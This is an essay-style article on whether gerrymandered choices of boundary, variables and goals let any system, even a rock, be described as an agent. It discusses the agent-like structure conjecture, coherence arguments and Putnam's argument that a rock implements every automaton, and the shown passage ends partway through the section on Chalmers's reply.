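# Gerrymandered boundaries and the claim that any system can be described as an agent

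## Boundaries, variables and the conjecture about agents

In artificial intelligence and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to bring about some outcome. People are the standard example. Dogs, chess programs and companies usually count too, some writers include thermostats, and almost nobody includes rocks. To call something an agent, someone has to specify which part of the world it is, which variables describe it and what its goal is. With a dog, these hardly feel like choices, because its skin is an obvious boundary and hunger is an obvious motive. The choices are much harder with a company or a network of computer programs, and two observers who choose differently can agree about every physical fact but disagree about whether an agent is present.

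### States, partitions and labels

The simplest description of a physical system is a set of states and an update rule, which gives the next state for each current one. For example, a room with a heater on a thermostat might have ten possible temperatures, the whole degrees from 15 to 24, and a heater switch that is either on or off, which makes twenty states. Each minute the switch goes on if the temperature is below 20 and off otherwise. The room then warms by one degree if the switch is on and cools by one if it is off. Whichever state the system starts in, within five minutes it is alternating between 20 degrees with the switch on and 19 degrees with the switch off.

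A partition sorts the states into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. One partition of the room puts the ten states below 20 degrees in one group and the other ten in a second. Naming the groups "cold" and "warm" gives a labelling, a many-to-one map from physical states to labels. For example, sixteen degrees with the switch off and eighteen degrees with the switch on both map to "cold".

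Labels discard information, so there may be no rule that gives the next label from the current one. A "cold" room at 16 degrees will still be "cold" in a minute, but a "cold" room at 19 degrees will be "warm". One common solution is to use probabilities. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), describes a can-collecting robot whose battery is labelled only "high" or "low". If the robot starts a search at "high", it ends at "high" with some fixed probability and at "low" otherwise. The exact charge would presumably do much to determine which, but the labels leave it out.

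Another way to label the heated room's states is by whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature changes by exactly one degree a minute, so the labels follow a perfect rule, alternating every minute, but nobody would choose them to explain the heating. Twenty states can be partitioned in more than 51 trillion ways, and the definition of a partition doesn't favour any of them.

Dividing a system into two interacting parts is a different operation. Each state becomes a pair, such as (18 degrees, on), with one member for each part, and the update rule shows how each part affects the other. The pairs are obvious in the example because it was described from the start as a room and a switch. A physicist who started with a list of all the atoms would have to decide where the switch ends and whether the temperature sensor belongs with the switch or with the surrounding air.

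### The agent–environment loop

Most formal work on agents begins with such a division already in place. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, sets it out in a general form, and notes that the same arrangement appears in the standard textbooks of artificial intelligence and, under the names "controller" and "plant", in control theory. He calls one half the environment and the other half the policy. He prefers "policy" to "agent" because the half in question may or may not turn out to be an agent. Each half has an internal state, and one turn of the loop goes like this:

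1. The environment, in state *e*, emits an observation *o*.
2. The policy receives *o* and moves from its internal state *m* to a new state *m′*.
3. The policy, now in *m′*, emits an action *a*.
4. The environment receives *a* and moves from *e* to *e′*, and the next turn begins.

In the heated room, *e* is the temperature and *m* is the setting of the switch. The observation is a temperature reading, and the action is sending current to the heater or withholding it. In general, the policy receives only the observation, which may leave out most of what happens in the environment.

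Altair makes the important point, in parentheses, that the setting is symmetrical between the two halves. If we swap the names in the example, the room becomes the policy and the switch becomes the environment. The switch setting is then the observation and the temperature is the action, and the loop runs exactly as before if the turn starts one step later. An asymmetry appears only when Altair adds a measure of performance, which he defines over the sequence of environment states. He presents this as a decision about where to look for agent-like behaviour.

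Altair also assumes the boundary between agent and environment from the outset, and says his setting is not one of "embedded agency". That phrase comes from the survey *Embedded Agency* (2019), which contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, receiving pixels and pressing buttons. Emmy acts in the real world, where she is made of the same material as everything around her and has no well-defined channels for input and output. Standard theories of rational action describe Alexei, but for Emmy even the extent of the agent can be unclear. If the world contains a second copy of her, running the same code with the same experiences, then whether her decision controls one body or two depends on where one draws the line around "her". Altair leaves this aside because frameworks of embedded agency seem to him substantially harder, and he wants some chance of making progress.

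Practitioners set the boundary between agent and environment by convention. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles and skeleton. They add that the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes. In an exercise about driving, they note that the actions could be movements of the wheel and pedals, torque on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask students whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is "a free choice", and the chapter does not give an answer.

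This freedom to choose the boundary is mostly harmless for an engineer, although it affects the mathematics. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that processes its input before learning from it. The problem is the same whether that first step is treated as part of the agent or part of the environment. But the value functions, which give the expected reward from each situation, differ between the two formulations, and the same method of analysis can yield different performance guarantees for them. Jiang therefore analyzes one widely used algorithm in a way that gives the same result wherever the boundary lies. This works because both formulations describe a task that someone had already specified. It is harder to determine whether any boundary encloses an agent in the first place.

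### Behaviour and structure

Agent-like behaviour is steering the world towards a narrow set of outcomes across varied circumstances. Altair explains that the agent-like thing makes the system evolve differently from how it would have by default. The narrower the set of outcomes, the more agent-like the behaviour. Agent-like structure is internal, and in Altair's working hypothesis it has three components: a world-model that improves with observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

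Systems with the same behaviour can differ in structure. *Behavior versus structure*, an explainer from the research group Dovetail, identifies behaviour with a mathematical function from observations to actions, which is a set of input–output pairs. The formulas *x* + *x* and 2*x* give the same pairs by different operations. Quicksort and bubblesort, two procedures for sorting a list, return the same result through different steps. Infinitely many procedures compute any given computable function, and properties such as running time or length belong to the procedure.

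The thermostat shows the gap on a small scale. It reduces twenty starting states to two, and internally it only makes a comparison with the number 20. Altair's own example is a maze without loops. A policy that follows the left-hand wall always gets out but has no interesting agency, so he wants a diverse class of environments. Diversity alone does not rule out a lookup table, a policy that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any policy that performs well, there could be a table that performs equally well. Such a table is enormous (with two possible observations, twenty steps require more than a million rows), so Altair proposes to exclude tables by limiting the length of a policy's description.

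According to the explainer, a system's internal mechanism matters even when its behaviour is good, because tests cover only some inputs and the mechanism determines what happens on the rest. A system with agent-like structure would keep steering towards its goals in situations that nobody had tried. That makes it more useful and, if its goals are bad, more dangerous.

### The conjecture

The agent-like structure conjecture is the claim that systems with robust agent-like behaviour probably have agent-like structure. According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant raised the idea in this field in a short 2019 post, and it gained popularity through a version by John Wentworth. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) starts from a wording by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and its proof. In Kwa's wording, if a system steers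 far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space, it very likely has an internal world-model and search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's size or its power to optimise increases. Wentworth later corrected "steers" to "robustly steers", because Kwa's wording had left out robustness.

Wentworth models the world as a large graph. Each node is a variable, the links show which variables depend directly on which, and some subgraph is designated "the system". He measures distance from the system with nested Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. He offers the graph as a prototype and would accept other frameworks. In the graph version, the conjecture applies only after someone has marked out the subgraph.

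Wentworth also draws boundaries inside the system. He defines a search process as a component that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan. Apart from statistical noise, it must interact with the rest of the system only through that goal and plan. The world-model must be a separate component in the same way, though he is less sure what should pass in and out of it. A commenter on the post doubts that real systems need to divide so neatly. He sketches an algorithm that samples many candidate models of the world and adjusts its plan a little for each, giving more weight to models that fit the data better. It should arrive at the same plan as a system with a proper world-model, using more computation but never storing such a model in memory. If he is right, good performance alone would not guarantee the neat division. Efficiency might still favour it,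 and he would like to see a proof of that.

None of this is yet a precise mathematical statement. Altair says he does not strictly have even a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a truth-value and he has given most of his objects a type but no definition. He would like a formula that takes the length of a policy's description, how long the policy ran and how well it did, and returns the least degree of agent structure the policy must have, but "degree of agent structure" is one of the undefined terms. Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", and *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place, still described it as a question in March 2026.

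Some theorems concern one component, the world-model. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an optimal policy reveals about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. A policy in their setting assigns one action to each state, so there are *mⁿ* policies. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the transition probabilities of the actions on which it and a second policy differ produces an environment where the second is best. Every policy is therefore best in an equally large share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best shrinks the space of candidate environments by a factor of *mⁿ*. This gives *n* log₂ *m* bits of information, or ten bits with ten temperatures and two switch settings.

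The result is exact, but it is much weaker than the conjecture. It measures how much information a policy contains, and Harwood and colleagues say themselves that it doesn't establish what form a world-model takes. It also assumes that the policy can observe the complete state of the environment, whereas Wentworth's terms exclude a solution with no hidden state. Finally, the number of bits depends on the variables used to describe the environment. If the same room is described with twenty temperature values instead of ten, the theorem gives twenty bits.

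Two related results go further in some respects. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows, in Harwood and colleagues' summary, that one can extract an approximate description of the environment from a policy that is good at a wide enough range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent must have predictive internal state to achieve low average regret (a small shortfall from the best possible score) on certain families of prediction tasks, which is closer to a claim about structure. But both theorems assume that the agent has already been marked off and its actions listed, so they don't help to find it.

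### Gerrymandering

The word "gerrymander" dates from 1812, when Governor Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts approved an electoral map with one district that resembled a salamander. To gerrymander is to choose an election result first and then draw district lines that produce it, without changing any votes. Suppose nine of fifteen neighbourhoods favour one party and six the other, and the map must have five districts of three neighbourhoods each. If the mapmaker puts two of the smaller party's neighbourhoods in each of three districts, that party wins three of the five seats. Gerrymandered districts often have odd shapes, but an odd shape is weak evidence of gerrymandering, since a district may wind because it follows a river.

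The same thing can happen with boundaries and variables. A carving is a full choice of boundary, variables and labels. A gerrymandered carving is one that somebody contrives, usually after the fact, to make a system fit a chosen description. Someone could define "the agent" as the left half of the heater and a lamp in the next street. Someone could also watch the room cool from 24 degrees to 20, write down each state, and then label the states "far from the goal", "nearer" and so on up to "arrived". Both carvings satisfy the definitions given above. Most people will feel that using them is cheating, but it is surprisingly hard to say which rule they break.

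*Defining agents*, another of Dovetail's pages, sets the goal of finding a formal criterion that could determine whether a system contains an agent and, if so, where. But with enough freedom to choose the boundary, variables and goal, perhaps any system can be described as pursuing a goal, even a rock, which one could describe as a thermostat. Any such criterion would then find agents everywhere, the word "agent" would not distinguish a person from a rock, and every system would satisfy the conjecture's premise. Avoiding this would require either a principled reason to reject some carvings or an account of agency that accepts its dependence on the choice of carving.

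## The argument that any system can be described as an agent

The argument that a rock counts as an agent is short, and most of its premises look harmless one at a time. It goes like this:

1. A system is an agent if it fits the definition of an agent under at least one carving.
2. Any ranking of outcomes can serve as the system's goal.
3. Any region of the world can serve as the agent, with everything else as its environment.
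4. Any collection of physical states can serve as one value of a variable, whether or not its members have anything in common.
5. A carving fits a system if it matches what the system actually did.
6. For any system that passes through enough distinct states, some choice of goal, boundary and labels matches what it actually did and presents it as the pursuit of that goal.

So every system that passes through enough distinct states is an agent.

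Premise 6 is a true mathematical claim. The other five are decisions about how to use the word "agent". Premises 2, 3 and 4 let us choose goals, boundaries and labels freely, and any one of these freedoms can cause problems on its own.

### Free goals

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) observe that one can read a goal into any system with outputs. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so.

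There is a general method for constructing such goals. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For any system, we can define *U*(*h*, *a*) as 1 if the system would take action *a* after the history of events *h*, and as 0 if it wouldn't. The system then scores 1 at every step, the maximum, and a system that acts differently even once scores less over the same number of steps. (If acting differently could prolong the run, it might still lead to a higher total, so a careful version of *U* gives 0 at every step after the first departure.) A thermostat with crossed wires, which heats the room only when it is already warm, maximises its own *U* as perfectly as a working thermostat does.

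This recipe became important in a debate about advanced AI. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. According to coherence arguments, a capable agent would avoid such losses and so behave as if it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. Some people concluded that a capable AI would have to pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his reasoning to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function is therefore not enough for goal-directed behaviour. A robot whose motors run on random numbers maximises the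 *U* that rewards each twitch, but it isn't trying to twitch. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

Shah's reasoning and the argument about the rock both rely on the fact that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The argument about the rock combines this fact with premise 2, that any utility function can count as a goal, to conclude that everything has a goal. Shah starts from the observation that some things plainly have no goals, and so in effect rejects premise 2. His approach seems better, because it is much clearer that the twitching robot has no goal than that any general principle about what can count as a goal is true. But rejecting premise 2 leaves open which utility functions are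 goals.

Shah's critics mostly want to add to his account. The *Comment* calls his argument "technically sound" but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link than the one Shah attacked, a pressure towards goals rather than a logical guarantee of them. If she is right, that pressure matters for predictions about AI systems, but it doesn't make the twitching robot's *U* a goal.

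A natural fix is to require that a goal concern states of the world and not the actions that produce them. This rules out some behaviour. Suppose a man paces between his kitchen and his hall although he could stay in either, and suppose the value of his afternoon is the sum, minute by minute, of the value of the room he is in. If one room is worth more, he should stay there. Pacing can be the best thing to do only if the two rooms are worth exactly the same, in which case any other way of dividing his time between them is equally good. But the requirement doesn't rule out the rock. If a rock never returns to an earlier state, a utility function can assign 1 to each state it passes through and 0 to every other state, and no other behaviour could score higher.

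The case where everything is worth the same also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a record of behaviour the reward that the behaviour was maximising. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more on average, so if the reward is zero in every situation, every policy is optimal. Abel and colleagues trace this result to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a solution for problems with entropy regularisation, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random.

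The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes some of the reward functions that fit as "just silly", and gives the zero reward as its example. In the heated room, with its ten temperatures and two switch settings, the zero reward makes all 1,024 possible policies optimal. *U* is also silly, because it makes only the observed policy optimal, and does so only because somebody copied that policy into it. Nobody could use *U* to predict the switch without already knowing what the switch would do. All this assumes that the system maximises its reward without error. If it might plan badly, the same action could come from a good planner with one goal or a bad planner with the opposite goal.

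A numerical measure might expose these trivial goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed one in bits, the unit of information that corresponds to one yes-or-no answer. He ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divides by the total number to get the chance that a random pick would do as well. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that chance. For example, the thermostat brings the heated room to one of two states out of twenty. If those two share the top rank, a random pick would do as well one time in ten, so the thermostat scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

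If someone tosses a coin thirty times and then declares the resulting string of heads and tails the favourite, only one of the 2³⁰ possible strings (a little over a billion) is at least as good as the favourite. The coin therefore scores 30 bits, the maximum possible and about nine times the thermostat's score. It would have scored 30 bits whatever happened, because the ranking was chosen after the result was known. The measure takes the ranking as an input and provides no way to check it. Other proposed measures have the same limitation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several proposals, assumes that someone has supplied a preference ordering or a utility function, along with a default probability for each outcome.

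Yudkowsky raises the problem of the coin himself and answers it with message length. Telling someone what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total message needed to describe what happens. The string takes 30 bits to write out directly. Calling it a mind's favourite string doesn't shorten the message, because specifying the favourite takes the same 30 bits and the mind must be described as well. He adds a restriction for a coin that always lands heads, where a goal would shorten the message a great deal, but "it always lands heads" shortens it just as much without mentioning a goal. In his view, talk of goals is worthwhile when we can predict the final outcome but not the steps towards it. For example, when some roads are closed, we might not know which streets a driver will take home but still be confident that she will get there.

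Even with a ranking fixed in advance, an unlikely outcome is not always evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on the post pointed out that if every real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Free boundaries

Some freedom over boundaries is sensible. Abel and colleagues retell an example from the physicist Niels Bohr about a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may belong with the surroundings or with the person's means of acting and perceiving. The problem is that premise 3 allows every boundary. If a rock lies on the floor of the heated room, the boundary can be drawn around the rock, the switch and the heater. This system keeps the room near 20 degrees, so it is as much an agent as the thermostat was, and the rock is part of it. Any object can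 be made part of an agent in this way. One could require every part to contribute, but premise 3 doesn't include that condition, and it might also exclude a person's hair from the person.

The laws of physics don't seem to distinguish agents from other systems either. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, assumes that these laws are the same everywhere, whether or not a volume of space contains humans. Intuitively, volumes with humans still differ from those without. To study the difference, he uses multivariate Markov chains, which are simple model universes made of many variables whose values at one moment fix the probabilities of their values at the next. At the time of writing, he found no formally defined and accepted way to identify entities even in these models.

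Part of the difficulty is that things move. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. No cell belongs to the glider permanently, so its boundary has to travel with it. Biehl explains that methods which identify structures separately at each moment must then match them up from one moment to the next, and that this usually fails when two gliders collide. He prefers to look for patterns in space and time together. This avoids the matching but leaves far more patterns to choose from. A row of only ten cells watched for eight moments contains 2⁸⁰ of them, more than a million billion billion, and nearly all are scattered cells that nobody would call a thing. His own criterion keeps a pattern only if every part of it makes every other part more probable. He accepts that soap bubbles also pass this test,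 so a boundary that passes it may still not enclose an agent.

A boundary can also enclose too many agents. *Embedded Agency* points out that the parts of a real-world agent can work against each other. If a company's sales department undermines its legal department, Premise 3 permits us to draw a boundary around the company and describe one agent with muddled goals, or to draw one around each department and describe two agents with clear goals.

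### Free labels: a rock described as a thermostat

Premise 4 allows disjunctive states, which have the form "this physical state, or that one, or that one", where the members have nothing else in common. Ordinary labels also cover many physical states, but those states share a property. "Cold" covered ten states of the heated room, all with a temperature below 20 degrees. If the states under a label don't have to share a property, it is possible to choose labels that describe even a rock as an agent.

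The rock lies on a hillside for eight hours. Sunlight, dust and slow wear leave it in a slightly different state each hour, and we can call these states s1 to s8. Let "room cold" mean that the rock is in s1, s2, s5 or s6, and let "room warm" mean that it is in one of the other four. Let "heater on" mean that the rock is in s2, s3, s6 or s7, and "heater off" that it is in one of the rest. A crude thermostat and the room around it would obey two rules:

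- The heater is on next exactly if the room is cold now.
- The room is warm next exactly if the heater is on now.

The table gives the labels for each state and what the two rules require one hour later.

| State | Room | Heater | Required next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | cold | off | cold, on |
| s2 | cold | on | warm, on |
| s3 | warm | on | warm, off |
| s4 | warm | off | cold, off |
| s5 | cold | off | cold, on |
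| s6 | cold | on | warm, on |
| s7 | warm | on | warm, off |
| s8 | warm | off | (the run ends) |

In s1 the room is cold and the heater is off, so in s2 the heater should be on and the room still cold. In s2 the room is cold and the heater is on, so in s3 the room should be warm and the heater still on. In s3 the room is warm, so the heater should be off in s4, while the heat from s3 should keep the room warm for another hour. In s4 the room is warm and the heater is off, so in s5 the room should be cold and the heater still off. All these predictions are correct, and the steps from s5 to s8 repeat those from s1 to s4. The rock therefore passes all fourteen checks, one for each of the two rules at each of the seven steps. It even achieves something that looks like a goal, since the "room" is never cold for more than two hours in a row.

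Each of the eight states can take any of four labels (cold and off, cold and on, warm and on, warm and off), so there are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to label the run. Each label fixes the next, so the label for s1 determines the other seven, and only four labellings obey both rules. A labelling picked at random has a 1 in 16,384 chance of being one of them. Success would have been remarkable if someone had chosen the labels before the rock's day on the hillside, with no idea which states would follow which. But anyone can work out the four successful labellings afterwards, because they depend only on the order of the states. The same four would work for eight successive states of a cloud or a cooling cup of tea.

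The states have to be distinct. A lamp that flickers between two physical states could not be described as the thermostat in this way, because the rules cycle through four labels and one physical state can't have two labels. A rock contains so many atoms that it will probably never be in exactly the same state twice, so in practice the condition is easy to meet.

The rock can have an agent–environment boundary too. To divide its eight states between a two-valued part and a four-valued part, someone has to write each state as a different pair of values. There are 35 ways to split the states into two groups of four, one for each value of the smaller part. There are 24 ways to match the members of one group with the members of the other, so that each matched couple shares a value of the larger part. This gives 840 possible boundaries. In one of them, the two-valued part is the heater, and the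 four-valued part is a room with the values {s1, s2}, {s3, s4}, {s5, s6} and {s7, s8}. The room is cold in {s1, s2} and {s5, s6} and warm in the other two. The heater's next setting depends only on whether the room is cold, as a thermostat's does. The room's next value depends on its present value and on the heater. Except that both parts change at once here, this is the loop of observations and actions from the standard formal treatments of agents. However, no piece of the rock is the heater, and "heater on" is only a name for the states the rock was in at hours two, three, six and seven.

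The description fails when something unexpected happens to the room. Suppose a draught chills it at the fourth hour, when it would otherwise have been warm. A real thermostat that followed the two rules would have the heater on at the fifth hour and the room warm again at the sixth. But nothing on the hillside corresponds to the draught. At the fourth hour the rock is in s4, labelled "warm", and at the fifth it is in s5, labelled "heater off". The room remains "cold" through s6. The rock does not respond to the draught, because the labels describe one undisturbed day and a chill in the "room" cannot affect any part of the rock.

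The labels would still work after some changes. If the rock went from s8 back to s1 and repeated its day, it would still obey both rules, since a warm room with the heater off should be followed by a cold room with the heater still off. But a thermostat has to handle events that nobody listed. A defender of the description might pick a real event, such as a walker kicking the rock, and call that the draught. The kick would put the rock in a ninth state, which has no label. The defender could watch what the rock did next and choose a label to fit, but that is how the original labels were chosen.

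### What free carving does to the conjecture

The agent-like structure conjecture has a clause about behaviour and a clause about structure. Allowing boundaries to be drawn freely in either clause ruins the conjecture, but in a different way for each.

If the "behaviour" clause lets us draw boundaries however we like, every system counts as behaving like an agent. The conjecture then covers rocks, and it implies that most of them contain a world-model, a planner and a representation of goals. Rocks contain none of these under any ordinary way of looking inside them, so the conjecture is false. But the reason is trivial, and we learn nothing about chess programs or dogs from it.

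If the "structure" clause allows any carving, the conjecture is trivially true. Someone could record eight successive internal states of a real planning program and use them to label the rock's states s1 to s8. The rock would then have a "world-model", a "planner" and "goals" in the same sense that it had a heater. Hilary Putnam used much the same method to argue that a rock runs every program. Since every system has agent-like structure under such a labelling, good behaviour is no evidence of anything inside the system. The conjecture is also trivially true if both clauses allow any carving.

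In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair runs every policy in every environment, scores the results, and discards the policies that score badly. He assumes one measure of performance for all of them, chosen before they are scored. The order matters because any policy does perfectly on some measure, but no single measure gives every policy a perfect score unless it scores them all the same, as the zero reward does.

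If each policy could instead have its own measure, chosen afterwards, the policy "always leave the heater off" could be given a measure that rewards leaving the heater off, and it would score perfectly. Its description is a few words long, so the limit on length that Altair uses against lookup tables would not exclude it. He also suggests requiring robustness, since a finite table may have no row for an observation from a larger class of environments. That would not exclude the policy either, because it specifies an action and meets its own goal in every environment. Yet it has no world-model, no planner and presumably no agent structure. Altair hopes for a formula that would give the least agent structure a policy must have, given its length, running time and performance. The formula would have to return zero for this policy, so it could not guarantee any agent structure in other policies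 with the same values of all three.

Altair would find a disproof of the conjecture as exciting as a proof, and Dovetail gives practical reasons to care about either result. If the conjecture is mostly true, a system's outward behaviour could be used to bound how agentic it is inside. That would be useful for AI systems, since training selects them for performance. If the conjecture is false, some systems can perform reliably across many environments without being agents inside, which would make them less dangerous. Neither conclusion follows if the conjecture fails only because of cases like rocks, or holds only because any system can be described as an agent.

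### Which premise to reject

Premise 6 holds because the construction used for the rock works for any sequence of distinct states. Anyone who wants to deny that the rock is an agent must therefore reject another premise, and the main proposals differ in which one they reject.

Requiring counterfactual robustness means rejecting premise 5. A description would have to match what the system *would* do under other conditions as well as what it did, so the draught would be evidence against describing the rock as an agent. This requirement is compatible with premise 2, so it doesn't rule out "always leave the heater off". Limiting complexity means rejecting the unrestricted forms of premises 2 and 4. *U* would be suspicious because it contains a copy of the whole policy, and "room cold" would need a reasonably short definition in physical terms. Requiring a goal-based description to do better than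 a mechanical one means rejecting premise 1. A description that fits would no longer be enough if a simpler one without goals predicted just as well. Yudkowsky handles the coin that always lands heads this way.

Philosophers who appeal to natural properties deny premise 4 because they think s1, s2, s5 and s6 do not form a real kind. Requirements about separate physical parts and Markov blankets mainly restrict premise 3, since under them the heater would have to be an identifiable piece of the rock. Supporters of the theory of natural abstractions deny both premises. They expect many different observers to settle on roughly the same variables, and they would not expect anyone to settle on the rock's "heater" independently.

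Abel and colleagues give up premise 1 in a different way. They hold that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what to count as the system, its actions, its goals and its adaptation. If the rock fits the definition under some carving, it is an agent only relative to that frame. This blocks the conclusion but leaves open which frame to use, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible.

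## The parallel argument that a rock runs every program

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1970s about whether ordinary objects run programs. This is the closest parallel to the debate about whether a rock is an agent, and it has made more progress, largely because agents don't yet have the kind of precise mathematical definition that programs do. Many people in the debate about programs hold that anything that runs the right program has a mind. If a rock runs every program, it runs the right one, so either rocks have minds or the theory is false.

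An automaton is an abstract machine with a set of states and a rule for moving between them. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation it runs. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) sets out the argument in two premises.

1. For every physical object and every automaton, there is a mapping from the object's states to the automaton's states under which changes in the object mirror the automaton's transitions.
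2. An object implements an automaton if such a mapping exists.

So every physical object implements every automaton.

Most critics attack premise 2, known as the "simple mapping account". *Computation in Context* (2024) grants that the account is attractive at first sight because it relies only on the familiar idea of a structure-preserving map, but reports that it is widely thought untenable. The conclusion would also be awkward outside philosophy. Shagrir gives the example of the *n*-queens problem, the task of placing *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another. Computer scientists have worked hard to replace slow algorithms for this problem with fast ones. If rocks run every program, any rock is already solving it by both the slow and fast methods at once.

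### The pail and the wall

According to Shagrir, Ian Hinckfuss gave an early version of the argument in the 1970s. He pointed out that if someone sorted its states suitably, a bucket of water in the sun could implement the functional organisation of a human agent, the pattern in which a person's inner states lead to one another and to behaviour.

John Searle claimed in 1990 that the wall behind him runs WordStar, an early word processor. *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) retells the argument with Microsoft Word. A brick wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms. Searle thought that with so much activity, some pattern in it almost certainly has the same structure as the electrical activity in a computer running the program.

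Searle didn't prove this, and it would be fair to ask him to produce the pattern. Jack Copeland later supplied a proof, which Shagrir summarises. For any object with enough distinguishable parts, and any algorithm for a standard type of computer, the parts can be labelled so that the object satisfies a full specification of that computer running that algorithm. The labelling lets the computer's registers (its memory slots) occupy different parts of the object at different times. Copeland did not accept that walls run word processors, and took his proof to show that the notion of implementation it relied on was flawed.

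### Putnam's proof

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata without inputs, in which the current state alone fixes the next one. Putnam's example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof along these lines:

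1. Take any ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Its total physical state, specified in perfect detail, is never the same twice.
2. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let *s*₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Since no total state repeats, none of these sets overlap.
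3. Define the physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and the physical state *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B. During the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, which corresponds to ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. We write down the states that the automaton would go through, match them in order with the states of the rock, and group the rock states that share a label. Describing the rock as a thermostat uses this method with four labels instead of two.

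Putnam argues in step 1 that an ordinary object never repeats a state, because radiation from natural clocks reaches it and keeps changing it. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources could sometimes cancel out and let a state recur. He accepts the step anyway, since a proof that covered only objects whose states never repeat would still be troubling.

The meanings of *a* and *b* stay the same over time, although some critics claim they change. The set of physical states that makes up *a* is the same at 12:00 as at 12:06, and the times only pick out its members. A more common objection is that *a* and *b* are unnatural. Chalmers does not pursue it because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Sprevak adds that many legitimate physical states are also disjunctions. For example, a given net electric charge covers many unrelated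 arrangements of particles.

Putnam also wanted to show that being in *a* causes the rock to enter *b*. He argued that a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state in one minute, and the conditions at its boundary from then on, could predict that it would be in *b* in the next. Chalmers objects that the being shouldn't be allowed to know the later boundary conditions. They include every influence that will reach the rock during the next minute, so unsurprisingly they determine what the rock will do.

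### A trace and the rules behind it

Chalmers's main objection is that Putnam's rock reproduces only a trace of the automaton, the sequence of states on one run. Anything that implements the automaton goes through the states ABABABA, but the converse doesn't follow. An automaton is a set of rules, and on Chalmers's account a system implements it only if the system is counterfactually robust, in the sense that the rules hold however it comes to be in a given state.

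Putnam's rock fails in two ways. The transitions it did make are unreliable, because the labels depend on exactly what happened around the rock during those seven minutes. If one extra photon had hit the rock, or if the Sun had been a centimetre further away, to use Sprevak's examples, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to transitions the automaton did not use. Suppose the automaton has further states C and D, and a rule that C leads to D. A run that alternates between A and B never reaches C, so no physical state of the rock is labelled C, and it cannot be true that the rock *would* go from C to D.

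Putnam objected to appeals to counterfactuals that rely on David Lewis's theory of causation. On that theory, *a* causes *b* only if *b* would not have occurred without *a*, and to assess this we have to ask which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Putnam thought this notion of similarity was vaguer than the notion of implementation it was supposed to clarify. But Chalmers's conditionals don't depend on similarity, because they require the system to go from *a* to *b* in all situations where it is in *a* (or perhaps most of them), whether or not those situations resemble the actual one. He compares this to the law of gravity, which wouldn't be a law if it held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

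### Clocks and dials

Chalmers's 1996 paper shows that a small change to the rock is enough to satisfy these conditionals. Sprevak recounts that Chalmers had at first presented them as enough to defeat Putnam's argument, and that many others agreed.

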